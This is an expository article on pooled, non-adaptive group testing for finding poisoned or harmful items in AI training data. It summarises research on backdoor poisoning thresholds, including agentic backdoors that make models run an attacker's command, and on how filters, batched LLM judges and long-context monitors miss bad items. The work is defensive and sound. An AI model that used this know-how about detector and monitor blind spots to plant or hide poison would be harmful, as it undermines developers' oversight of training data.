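# Pooled auditing of training data: non-adaptive group testing with provenance as side information

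## The audit problem and the basics of group testing

Group testing finds a few bad items among many by testing mixtures of items instead of each item alone. It began with army blood tests in the 1940s and has since spread to DNA sequencing, computer networks and data storage. Pooled auditing applies the same idea to AI training data. An auditor combines training examples into pools, runs one test on each pool, and works back from the results to the examples that probably caused them. The same procedure could screen a large stock of model outputs for rare harmful ones. An item is therefore one training example or one model output. A defective item is one that the auditor wants to find, either because someone poisoned it (planted it to change the model's behaviour) or because it is harmful for some other reason.

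An auditor can also use provenance, the record of an item's source, contributor, date, collection route and later edits. Provenance is a kind of side information, which is any information other than test results about which items are likely to be defective. The auditor can also fix every pool before seeing any results, which makes the plan non-adaptive. Combining provenance with non-adaptive pooling looks attractive for training data, where records of origin often exist and a test can be slow. The combination is still a proposal, and the evidence for its parts comes from separate fields.

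### A few bad examples in a very large set

The running example is an invented dataset of 100,000 examples for fine-tuning (the later training that turns a general language model into an assistant or a specialist), with 500 examples from each of 200 sources. About 50 of the examples, or one in 2,000, are poisoned. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge an example properly, reading them all takes about 16,700 hours, or roughly eight years of one person's working time. Spot checks can easily miss the poisoned examples, since a random sample of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them.

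The best-known test of whether so few bad examples can do harm concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. The behaviour in this case was producing gibberish, which is harmless. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words).

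So the effect depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage of the data. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the size of the running dataset, made little difference to the effect of a given number of poisoned examples. A developer therefore can't rely on clean data to offset poisoned data.

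It seems safest to treat 250 documents as the number needed to teach one simple behaviour, and to expect harder behaviours to need more. Gibberish is easy to teach, and further clean training weakened the backdoors. The pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues followed through later training did not survive it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have since planted backdoors that survive a clean training pipeline and make a model acting as a software agent run an attacker's command. Their main experiments used far more poison, 0.1% of the training text. When they cut that to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the share of prompts on which the backdoor fired at least once in 32 tries fell from 20% to 1.4%, with a single training run at each rate.

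(Some damage does scale with the percentage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, looked at how a model's general quality declines as a larger share of its training text is corrupt, and found an approximate power law in that share. A search for rare items is the wrong tool there. Bad data in that quantity would show up in an ordinary sample.)

Automatic filters already screen web text for most training sets, but they mostly judge form. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the output of tools that website owners deploy against AI companies' crawlers. Two thirds of the code samples from one such tool contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of all its samples passed a public curation pipeline, compared with 95.0% of real source code. Output from these tools has reached Common Crawl,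 the web archive behind many training sets, and one page has reached a released training set, FineWeb. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates a 0.13% chance that text planted through a web page's comment section ends up in a training corpus. Even this low rate matters, because there are so many pages and an attacker needs so few documents.

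Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would need near-perfect recall, meaning it would have to catch nearly every bad item. Even a filter that catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250. The remaining option is to check content, which is expensive, so the auditor would like to run far fewer than 100,000 checks.

### Dorfman's blood tests

Dorfman (1943) addressed the same problem in screening army recruits in *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*. The United States was testing each recruit's blood separately for syphilis, and nearly all the tests came back negative. Dorfman proposed mixing the blood of several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears everyone in the pool. After a positive result, the laboratory retests each member separately.

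The saving is easy to work out. Suppose a fraction p of the men are infected and each pool holds m of them. The first round costs 1/m of an analysis per man. A pool is free of infection with probability (1 − p)^m, so a man faces a retest with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. The expected number of analyses per man is therefore

1/m + 1 − (1 − p)^m.

At an infection rate of 1%, the best pool size is 11, and the laboratory runs about 20% as many tests as it would testing individually. At 15% it runs 72% as many, and at 30% pooling saves almost nothing. For the running dataset, with p = 0.0005, the best pool size is 45 and the expected total is about 4,450 tests instead of 100,000. Roughly half of those are first-round pools and half are retests.

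Dorfman named two conditions for the scheme to be worthwhile. Defects must be rare, and a group must be easier or cheaper to observe than its members are one by one. The training-data problem easily meets the first condition, but the second is harder to meet. A laboratory analysis costs the same whether the tube holds blood from one man or eleven, whereas reading 45 training examples takes about 45 times as much work as reading one. Dorfman also notes in a footnote that syphilis tests are so sensitive that they turn positive even when the antigen is greatly diluted, but nothing guarantees that a test on pooled text will be as sensitive.

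### The OR rule and the test matrix

A test on Dorfman's pooled mixture is positive if at least one member of the pool is defective, and negative otherwise. The result is the logical OR of the members' conditions, so two defective items produce the same result as one.

Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026), in *Group Testing*, the standard survey of the mathematics, write n for the number of items, k for the number of defective ones and T for the number of tests. A test matrix records the plan. It has one row per test and one column per item, with a 1 wherever the item belongs to the pool. Here is a small one, for seven items and three pools:

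| Pool | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Item 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose pools A and C come back positive and B negative. The negative result clears items 2, 3, 6 and 7. If the auditor knows that at most one item is defective, it must be item 5, the only one in both A and C but not in B. This takes three tests, whereas testing each item separately would take seven. If two items could be defective, however, items 1 and 4 together would give the same three results as item 5 alone. No analysis of those results could distinguish the two cases, so the auditor needs more tests when more items may be defective.

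The example also involves two tasks, design and decoding. Design is choosing the matrix. Decoding is inferring which items are defective from the matrix and the test results, and the procedure that does this is called the decoder. The two tasks are fully separate only when the plan is non-adaptive, meaning that every pool is chosen before the first test, as in the table. Dorfman's scheme is adaptive because nobody knows which men need a retest until the first round of results is in.

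Tests can also be noiseless or noisy. A noiseless test follows the OR rule without fail. In a common noisy model, which *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections* (2026) adopts, each result flips from right to wrong with the same fixed probability, regardless of what the pool contains. Real errors may be less obliging. Dorfman already considered batches of chemicals, where the mixture shows the average impurity of its members, so that one bad batch among many good ones can slip under the limit. This is dilution, and it makes errors more likely in larger pools. (There are also tests that return a count of the defective items in the pool. They give more information per test, if anyone can build one.)

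The last choice is what counts as success. Exact recovery means identifying every defective item and no clean ones. Approximate recovery allows a few mistakes, and the auditor may weigh missed defective items differently from clean items wrongly flagged. In the running dataset, a developer may hardly notice losing 200 clean examples (0.2% of the data) along with the 50 poisoned ones, but missing half the poisoned examples would be more serious. Exact recovery is easier to analyze mathematically, and most of the theory uses it.

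### Priors and the counting bound

The number of tests an audit needs depends on how uncertain the auditor is at the start. A prior probability is the chance that an item is defective, judged before any test. The theory mostly uses two simple priors. In the first, which Aldridge and colleagues call the combinatorial prior, exactly k items are defective and every set of k items is equally likely to be the defective set. In the second, each item is defective with the same probability q, independently of the rest, so the total number of defective items is random. For the running dataset, that means either exactly 50 defective items or a probability of 0.0005 for each item, which gives 50 on average.

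A lower limit on the number of tests then follows from counting. Each test has two possible results, so T tests have at most 2^T possible patterns of results. Write C(n, k), "n choose k", for the number of ways to pick k items out of n. If two different sets of defective items led to the same pattern, the decoder could not tell them apart, so an auditor who wants to be right every time needs a separate pattern for each set. Hence 2^T must be at least C(n, k), or

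T ≥ log₂ C(n, k).

For n = 100,000 and k = 50, the right-hand side is about 616, so no scheme, adaptive or not, is guaranteed to identify all 50 poisoned examples with fewer yes-or-no tests.

Accepting a risk of failure does not reduce the number of tests needed by much. A decoder outputs one set for each pattern of test results, so it can correctly identify at most 2^T of the C(n, k) sets, and its chance of success is at most 2^T / C(n, k). With 606 tests, ten short of the bound, the chance of identifying all 50 correctly is below one in a thousand.

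The independent prior gives nearly the same answer, using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of one item is h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), so the entropy of all n items is n·h(q), or 620 bits here. This is about four bits more than before because the auditor no longer knows exactly how many items are defective. When provenance makes some items more suspect than others, their entropies differ and the total can fall.

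The bound of 616 tests is far below 100,000 because a pooled test can yield much more information than a test of one example. A yes-or-no test yields a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. Testing a single example from the running dataset yields about 0.006 bits, because the answer is almost certainly "clean". A pool of about 1,400 examples comes out positive half the time, so testing it yields about a full bit. The saving therefore depends on a test that can detect one poisoned example among 1,400.

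Group testing depends on three assumptions, all open to doubt. First, the auditor must have a pooled test that can check many examples at once with much less effort than checking them individually, and still detect the bad ones. Second, the test must follow the OR rule, at least approximately. This fails if clean examples mask a poisoned one, if harmless examples look harmful when pooled, or if the test turns positive only when a pool holds several defective items. Third, the items must be defective independently of one another. An attacker who controls one of the 200 sources has no reason to spread poison evenly over the others, so the 50 poisoned examples may well be clustered. Clustering would hurt a plan that assumed independence, but an auditor who expects it can make use of it.

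### When to fix every pool in advance

When tests are noiseless and the problem is very large, fixed pools can need almost as few tests as adaptive ones, even though an adaptive auditor can use each result to choose the next test better. Aldridge and colleagues show that the number of tests in a non-adaptive plan can come arbitrarily close to the counting bound, with a chance of error that approaches zero, provided k grows no faster than about n^0.409. Fifty in 100,000 corresponds to an exponent of 0.34, which is within that range. The result describes a limit, so a finite audit needs some additional tests. A fixed plan that must never fail needs more still, and the number grows roughly with the square of k.

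In return, the auditor mainly saves time. Suppose one test means a day of training a model. An adaptive search might divide the dataset into 50 blocks of 2,000 and keep halving each block that tests positive. Even a block with a single defective item needs about twelve tests in sequence, so the audit takes at least twelve days. With fixed pools and enough machines, every run can start at the same time. Speed is the usual reason for non-adaptive plans in other fields too. Aldridge and colleagues mention DNA laboratories that prefer not to stop their machines to rearrange samples, and *Verifiable Deep Quantitative Group Testing* (2025) calls such plans indispensable where many tests must run in parallel with little delay.

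An auditor's situation gives two more reasons to fix the pools in advance, though these are arguments rather than findings from the literature. First, an outside auditor may get a single window of access to a company's data, with no chance to return with a better question. The company can run a fixed list of pools within that window. Second, the auditor may want to keep interim results from the company. Under an adaptive plan, each new request reveals something about the last result. A company that sees the pools closing in on one supplier can guess what the tests have found, and could amend the supplier's records before the audit ends. A fixed plan reveals nothing until the end. It also protects the company, because the auditor can't steer the search towards a desired result halfway through.

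The pools should be drawn at random only after the dataset is frozen, because someone who knows the pools before contributing data could arrange the poison so that the decoder fails. If the random design treats all items alike, its average error is then the same whichever 50 examples the attacker chose.

Fixed pools are less useful where none of this applies. According to Aldridge and colleagues, the most widely used pooling method during the Covid-19 pandemic was still Dorfman's, which is simple and needs only two rounds. An in-house team with quick tests and permanent access to its own data might sensibly use it too.

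### The nearest published work

Searches of the preprint server arXiv, most recently in December 2026, found no system that combines fixed pools, provenance records and a test for poisoned or harmful items. The searches did not cover the wider web or companies' internal tools, so such a system may still exist. The survey by Aldridge and colleagues lists many uses of group testing in machine learning, including finding malicious participants when many parties train a model together, but it does not list auditing training data.

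Several papers address related problems. *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation* (2023) applies group testing to image screening, a task related to the search for harmful outputs. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) uses randomized experiments to estimate how training data affects a model's predictions, and it cites group testing. *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections* uses fixed pools and considers defective items that occur in clusters, but its items are people and the defect is an infection, for which a laboratory test that works on mixed samples already exists.

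## Testing a pool by having a model read it

The most direct pooled test is to show a detector many items at once and ask whether any of them is bad. The detector may be a language model that reads training examples or a smaller network trained to recognise one kind of bad content.

Such a test can take three forms. In a whole-pool verdict, the model reads every item and gives one answer for the whole pool, as the theory of group testing assumes. In batched verdicts, the model reads the items in one prompt but gives a separate answer for each. This isn't strictly group testing, since the separate answers already show which items are suspect and leave nothing to decode, but it is common and researchers have measured it closely. In merging, a neural network blends its internal representations of several items and classifies the blend, much as a laboratory mixes blood samples and tests the mixture.

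Asking a model for one verdict on a whole pool does not by itself reduce the amount of reading. At the counting bound for the running dataset, the auditor tests 616 pools of about 1,400 examples, so each example sits in eight or nine pools. A model that reads every pool in full therefore reads the dataset eight or nine times, compared with once if it checks each example alone. Pooling can still reduce total computation if each query has a large fixed overhead, such as long instructions, or if the detector can share work between examples.

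### Merging images inside a network

Liang and Zou (2020), in *Neural Group Testing to Accelerate Deep Learning*, tried to share work in image moderation, the search for forbidden pictures among the many that users upload. Their test set held 48,800 images, about 50 of which showed firearms, so one-by-one testing took 48,800 passes through the network. They compared three designs:

- Pixel merging averages the pixels of several images and classifies the blend.
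- Feature merging runs the first fifth of the network's layers on each image separately. For each feature, it keeps the highest value that any image in the group produced, and it runs the remaining layers once on the result.
- Tree merging works in stages, joining images in pairs and then pairs of pairs, with more layers in between.

To teach the network the OR rule, they retrained it briefly on groups of images, half of which contained a firearm.

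With pixel merging, recall of firearm images fell from 100% to 92% with two images per group and to 64% with four. Feature merging and tree merging found all 50 firearm images in groups of up to 16, although that result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The plan that needed the least computation used tree merging on groups of 16 and kept splitting and retesting the positive ones. It needed 26% of the computation of one-by-one testing. Fixed pools, with each image in two groups of four and all the tests run in one round, needed 61%.

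Merging also produced false alarms. In the version that follows Dorfman's two rounds, the number of retests shows how many groups tested positive. If the roughly 50 firearm images each fell in a different group, the published counts for feature merging imply the following rates.

| Images per group | Groups | Images retested | Clean groups flagged | Expected from single-image errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
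| 2 | 24,400 | 234 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 12,200 | 780 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 6,100 | 2,256 | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 16 | 3,050 | 6,288 | 11% | 2.8% |

The last column assumes that each clean image triggers the test as often in a group as it does alone, which is 0.18% of the time. In groups of 16, clean groups tested positive about four times as often as that. Retests removed nearly all the false alarms, but a fixed plan has no second round, so it must rely on overlapping pools.

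The layers that run on every image account for about 22% of the computation, so feature merging can't cut the total by more than a factor of about 4.5, however large the group. The counting bound doesn't reflect this limit because it counts tests, and a test of this kind takes more computation as the pool grows.

The 2023 follow-up, *Efficient Neural Network based Classification and Outlier Detection for Image Moderation*, made fixed pools more practical. Its network computes each image's early features once and reuses them in every pool that contains the image, so an image can belong to four pools instead of two. It processes 100 images at a time in 50 pools of eight, and no two images share more than one pool. The network predicts how many objectionable images a pool contains, rather than just whether it contains any. The method took about 61% of the computation of individual testing at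 every prevalence from 0.1% to 10%, with competitive accuracy.

At low prevalence, though, Dorfman's two rounds were faster. On a million images of which 0.1% showed firearms, individual testing took 5,899 seconds, the fixed pools took 3,004, and a two-round plan with pools of eight took 2,081. The fixed pools became faster only when about 4% of the images were objectionable. The running dataset is far below that, at 0.05%, so only running tests in parallel and limited access could justify fixed pools there.

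The network missed positive pools more often at low prevalence, because most positive pools then contained a single objectionable image. It also wrongly flagged 11% of clean pools when the task was to spot off-topic images of kinds absent from the training data, compared with 2% when the target was firearms. An auditor looking for unknown poison is closer to the off-topic case, and may have no labelled examples for training a merging network.

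Both projects used images, and Liang and Zou left text for future work. A different practice, batch prompting, has spread for text. A language model receives many items in one prompt and returns a verdict on each. This needs no retraining, and the items share one set of instructions.

### How companions change a verdict

Batch prompting assumes that the verdict on an item depends only on that item. Xie and Alanwar (2026) call this separability in *Judged in Company* and point out that nothing in an ordinary language model enforces it. When the model writes its verdict on the twelfth of 25 items, it has already processed the other 24 texts and its own first eleven verdicts. Interference is any change in the verdict caused by those other texts and verdicts.

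Xie and Alanwar took 2,000 items for each of three tasks: judging harm in social-media comments, grading students' short answers, and rating reviews from one to five stars. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged every item alone, then judged the same items in batches of 25, using three separate random assignments of items to batches. Since trivial changes can also alter a verdict, they measured how many decisions changed when they only renamed the item labels or reworded the instructions.

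Regrouping the items into different batches changed 11 to 22% of decisions on harm and grading, 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than the trivial changes did. The model graded one student's correct answer "correct" when it read the answer alone, "partial" in two of three batches and "correct" in the other, and it was confident each time. But batching barely changed accuracy, which Xie and Alanwar measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC changed by between −0.033 and +0.010.

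The effect was weaker for easy judgements and for larger models. On star ratings, where the models were nearly always right, a new deal changed only 2.9 to 3.9% of decisions. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, it changed 6 to 15% of decisions on harm and grading. But the decline with size was uneven. On harm, batched verdicts differed from single-item verdicts for 12% of items with a 14-billion-parameter model and 17% with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The experiments on open models included none above 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how the strongest current systems behave. They suggest that interference would affect verdicts on blatant poison less than verdicts on poison that takes some judgement to recognise.

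Smaller batches helped little. With five items in a prompt, 9 to 16% of decisions differed from the single-item verdicts, compared with 12 to 23% with fifty.

Testing each item several times and taking a majority vote removed less than half of the disagreement in both of Xie and Alanwar's experiments. When they reordered the same batch nine times and voted, 52 to 60% of the disagreement between two deals remained, partly because the items in the batch stayed the same. Voting over fifteen independent batches also changes which items are tested together, but the majority still differed from the single-item verdict for 8.4 to 17.8% of items. With one batch the figure was 10.9 to 19.8%, so the other fourteen removed only about a fifth of the disagreement.

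Voting reduces random errors, but much of the disagreement between judging comments alone and in batches was a consistent shift. One model, Gemma-4, flagged 49% of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31% when it saw them in batches. Most of the disagreement, though, was specific to particular comments. About four fifths of it remained after adjusting the threshold so that the model flagged the same share of comments in batches as it did alone.

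(The single-item verdict isn't the truth either. Where it differed from the majority of fifteen batches, the majority agreed with the human label more often than not in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Company changes verdicts, and sometimes it improves them.)

### Why accuracy can hold steady while verdicts change

Several studies have found batching safe. Xie and Alanwar cite Pipal and colleagues (2026), who found that batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% for most current models and lost less than two points of accuracy. Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, sorted survey responses into 16 topics with GPT-3.5, by now an old model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 82 or 83% for every batch size from 10 to 50. (The share of failures, where the model returned no prediction, rose from 2.9% to 41.5%,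 so the stable score concealed a different problem.)

These results don't contradict *Judged in Company*. Suppose a model judges 1,000 comments alone and gets 300 wrong, then judges them in batches and again gets 300 wrong. Accuracy is 70% both times. If only 200 of the errors are the same, each method makes 100 errors that the other doesn't, and 200 decisions differ. In general, for yes-or-no decisions, write e_A and e_B for the two error rates and e_AB for the share of items that both methods get wrong. The share of decisions that differ is then

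e_A + e_B − 2e_AB.

Accuracy determines the first two terms but not the third. At the error rates in these experiments (20 to 38%), accuracy can stay equal while anywhere from none of the decisions to 41–74% of them change.

Xie and Alanwar also show why a small disturbance can change many decisions. They assume that each item has an underlying score, that the model flags the item when the score passes a threshold, and that the scores follow a normal distribution. Let D be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the company an item keeps. With the threshold at the median, two random batches give different decisions for a share

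arccos(1 − D) / π

of items, which for small D grows with the square root of D. If company accounts for 1% of the variation, 4.5% of decisions change, and if it accounts for 10%, 14.4% do. AUROC falls only in proportion to D, so it hardly registers a disturbance of this size.

The right measure depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to know what share of a million comments is toxic can accept errors that cancel out. An auditor searching for 50 particular examples can't, because flagging a clean example doesn't make up for missing a poisoned one. Accuracy is useless here too, because a detector that labels the whole running dataset clean is 99.95% accurate.

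### Screening when positives are rare

Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, studied batching when positives are scarce. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, so someone must first screen hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few that belong. Hida and colleagues had two models screen the studies from five such reviews, singly and in batches of 20. The share of relevant studies ranged from 2.9% to 53% across the reviews. The batch size looked conservative because Fagerberg and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, had found that GPT-5-mini's overall sensitivity held steady up to batches of roughly 150 to 200 and then fell sharply.

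Batching changed 5.6 to 26.7% of Llama-3.3-70B's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3 to 14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. In one review, with 71 relevant studies among 2,048, it raised Llama's F2 score (like F1, but with more weight on recall) from 0.37 to 0.46, although it improved only 29 decisions and made 85 worse. Llama switched 101 studies from "exclude" to "include", only 29 of which were relevant. Those 29 raised F2 despite the wrong inclusions, which a searcher worried about missing studies might also accept, but they mean more studies to check by hand.

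The direction of the shift is more worrying for an audit. Batching raised Llama's inclusion rate by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points in the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies were relevant, but lowered it by 25 points in the balanced review. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may drift towards including a middling share of every batch, though their design can't confirm the cause. Stating the true share of relevant studies in the prompt changed none of Llama's 6,642 batched decisions. GPT-5-mini was steadier, and its inclusion rate moved by less than one point in three of the four low-prevalence reviews.

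A detector with Llama's shift would flag an extra 3,500 to 10,500 clean examples in the running dataset while searching for 50 poisoned ones. This is an extrapolation, because even the rarest positives in these reviews were almost 60 times as common as the poisoned examples.

### From separate verdicts to one verdict per pool

Both studies asked for a verdict on each item, so they are only indirect evidence about a whole-pool verdict. When Xie and Alanwar replaced the earlier verdicts in a model's partial output with verdicts from a different batch, 7 to 23% of decisions changed. That interference would disappear in a whole-pool test, where the model gives only one verdict. But the neighbouring texts would remain, and swapping those instead changed 9 to 26% of decisions.

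The OR rule also makes false alarms more likely, because one wrongly flagged example is enough to turn a clean pool positive. Suppose a whole-pool verdict behaves exactly like the OR of single-item verdicts, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of clean examples. It will then flag 36% of clean pools of 45 examples and practically every clean pool of 1,400. To keep false alarms below 10% in pools of 1,400, the detector may wrongly flag no more than about one clean example in 13,000, and few judgements about harm are clear-cut enough for that. A model that reads the pool as a whole might apply a stricter standard for flagging than it does to single items, but it would then be more likely to miss a mild case.

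### Dilution in long inputs

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) measured dilution directly in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They gave each model numbered sentences, some of them hateful, offensive or toxic, and asked it to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They kept the count of harmful sentences fixed while adding harmless ones, in prompts of 20 to 200 sentences.

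Recall and precision both fell as the number of harmless sentences in the prompt grew. The models could recognise toxic sentences shown one at a time, flagging 94 to 98% of them, but they also flagged a great many harmless ones. Harmful sentences near the start of a prompt were generally easier to find than those near the end, so an auditor should shuffle the order within each pool.

The models' estimates of how many sentences were harmful stayed close to the truth even when they picked the wrong sentences. This is encouraging for pooled testing, where the model only has to judge the pool as a whole and the decoder works out which items are responsible. But each of these prompts contained at least ten harmful sentences, making up at least 5% of its sentences. A model that correctly estimates "about ten in 200" may still fail to tell one from none, and in the running dataset roughly 70% of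 positive 1,400-example pools would hold exactly one poisoned example.

The pools would also be much longer. If a fine-tuning example averages 300 tokens, a pool of 45 examples has 13,500 tokens and a pool of 1,400 has 420,000. Most of the evidence at such lengths comes from monitoring, where one model checks the record of another AI system's work for harmful actions. *Classifier Context Rot* comes closest to testing a single verdict on a whole pool. It had leading models of early 2026 give one true-or-false answer per record, and they missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when the record included 800,000 extra tokens of harmless activity.

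Models differ a good deal in how they handle length. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), the performance of two of seven monitors collapsed as records grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the other five held steady or improved. Length can cause false alarms as well as misses. In *Paranoid Monitors*, standard monitors gave harmless records higher suspicion scores than malicious ones beyond 30,000 tokens. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that performance falls unevenly with length even on simple tasks. An auditor therefore has to measure sensitivity with the same model and pool size as the audit, rather than extrapolate from short pools.

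A record of one system's work is also more coherent than a set of unrelated training examples. This may make a stray harmful item stand out more, or it may make the item harder to judge because the reader has to follow the course of the work.

Shrinking the pools reduces dilution, but each test can then yield less information. A perfect test on a pool of 45 yields only about 0.15 bits, while a test on a pool of 1,400 that catches 70% of the bad pools and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones yields about 0.3 bits. If the auditor pays per test, large pools can therefore be the better choice, even with somewhat unreliable tests. If the auditor pays by the amount of text, they are a bad choice, since each large pool contains 31 times as much to read.

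### Telling dilution from interference

Dilution and interference can both make a detector miss a poisoned example in a pool, and a single miss isn't enough to tell which caused it. Dilution depends on how many clean items surround the poisoned one, while interference depends on which items they are and their order. Interference can also cause false positives.

An auditor can measure dilution and interference separately by planting known bad examples before the audit. To measure dilution, the auditor puts each planted example into random pools of increasing size and records the average detection rate at each size. To measure interference, the auditor keeps the size fixed, changes the other examples and their order, and records how much the detection rate varies from pool to pool. The auditor should also repeat some pools unchanged to find out how much of the variation is noise.

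The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Smaller pools help against dilution, but interference in *Judged in Company* was already strong with five items. Repetition helps only if the errors are independent. Suppose the detector catches a poisoned example 80% of the time on average, and every example is in five pools. If the errors are independent, the detector will catch a poisoned example in at least three of its five pools 94% of the time. But the average could also be 80% because the detector always catches four fifths of the poisoned examples and always misses the rest, in which case five pools do no better than one. The vote over fifteen batches suggests that real detectors partly behave this way, and a decoder that assumes independent errors would not account for it.

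### What the detector misses alone

Pooling can't make up for a detector that fails to recognise a bad example. Suppose the detector would recognise 30 of the 50 poisoned examples if it saw them one at a time. Under the OR rule, even perfect pools lead the auditor only to those 30. The other 20 behave like clean examples in every pool, so the auditor can't tell from the results that any were missed, and more pools or a better decoder won't change that.

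This is likely when the attacker is careful. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) found that the best of several data filters reached an F1 score of only 0.378 on poisoned examples that looked like ordinary contributions, and missed most of them.

One possible exception is examples that look suspicious only side by side, such as twenty otherwise ordinary answers that share the same odd phrase. A model that reads the whole pool might notice the repetition, which a model reading a single example could not. This would be a threshold effect, with the test turning positive only when a pool contains several defective items. Random pools are badly suited to it, since only about 3% of 1,400-example pools in the running dataset would contain three or more of the 50 poisoned examples. Pools drawn from a single source would bring related examples together far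 more often.

A detector that reads examples can judge them only by their text. A poisoned example does its damage through the model that trains on it, and it can do so without looking wrong to any reader.

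## Testing a pool by training on it

An auditor can expose poisoned examples that look innocent by training a model on the pool and measuring how the model behaves. If the pool contains enough poison, the model acquires the planted behaviour. Each test requires a training run, so most research on these tests tries to use fewer runs or replace them with something that takes less compute.

### Why the result is a number

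Suppose the auditor suspects that a certain phrase makes a model write gibberish. After training a model on a pool, the auditor can send it 200 prompts containing the phrase and count the gibberish replies, or record the probability the model assigns to gibberish. Both measures can take many values, and both vary between runs on the same pool because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. A cut-off would turn either measure into a yes or no but discard information.

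To use the number itself, the auditor needs a rule for how the effects of different examples combine. The simplest rule is addition. Let M be the test matrix, y the list of results (one per pool, measured from a clean baseline) and w the list of effects (one per example). Then

y = Mw,

so each pool's result is the sum of its members' effects. Clean examples have effects near zero, and the auditor looks for the examples that don't.

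Suppose each defective item in the small matrix of seven items and three pools adds 1 to the result of every pool that contains it. If only item 7 is defective, pools A, B and C give 1, 1 and 1. If items 5 and 7 are both defective, the pools give 2, 1 and 2. Under the OR rule, all three pools would be positive in both cases, and the auditor couldn't tell the cases apart.

Some ambiguity remains. Item 5 alone gives 1, 0 and 1, and so do items 1 and 4 together. With far fewer pools than examples, infinitely many lists of effects fit the same results, so the auditor has to assume something more, usually that few examples matter. A standard way to apply this assumption is to choose the w that minimizes

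½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁.

The first term measures how badly w fits the results. The second is a chosen weight λ times the sum of the absolute effects (the ℓ₁ norm), so it favours item 5, with a total effect of 1, over items 1 and 4, with a total of 2. This method, called the lasso, typically sets most effects to exactly zero.

### Training on random subsets

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin and colleagues apply the lasso to poisoned training data and suggest that ideas from group testing might improve their technique.

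Training once with an example and once without it is a poor way to measure the effect of poison, because the remaining poisoned examples still produce the same behaviour. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues added a small red square and a wrong label to 50 of 50,000 photographs, so that the trained model would misclassify any picture with the square. They could then discard a random half of the training data without changing the model's response to the square, so removing any single photograph would have had almost no effect.

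They therefore averaged over subsets of many sizes. Write U(S) for the score of a model trained on subset S, such as the probability it gives to the attacker's label for a test picture with the square. The average marginal effect of example i is

E[U(S with i) − U(S without i)],

where E denotes the average over random subsets S.

To estimate all these effects at once, they drew an inclusion probability p from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then included each example in a subset independently with probability p. They trained a model on the subset, recorded its score, and repeated the procedure thousands of times. Then they used the lasso to regress the scores on a matrix with entries proportional to 1/p for included examples and −1/(1 − p) for excluded ones, instead of ones and zeros. This scaling keeps the size of the subset from distorting the estimates.

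Lin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited runs, the best linear fit recovers the average marginal effects exactly, up to a known constant. The proof uses only the fact that each example is included independently once p is fixed, so the effects don't have to be additive. They also prove that, if only k of n examples have an effect, the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to k log n.

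The lasso doesn't determine how large an effect must be before the auditor flags an example. Lin and colleagues set this threshold using knockoffs, which are decoy columns in the matrix. Each decoy follows the same random rule as a real example but plays no part in training, so any effect the lasso assigns to it is due to chance. The auditor chooses the threshold based on how many decoys have large effects.

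In some experiments they trained every model from scratch. In others they used a warm start, briefly fine-tuning the finished model on each subset. In the photograph experiment, this took 7.9 seconds instead of 108.5. The table gives their main results, with the number of runs calculated from their formula.

| Poisoned items | Training | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50,000 photographs | from scratch | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
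| 50 of 50,000 photographs | warm start | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| 20 of 49,970 photographs | from scratch | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| 20 of 49,970 photographs | warm start | 15,000 | 99% | 65% |
| 10 of 3,578 writers of digits | from scratch | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
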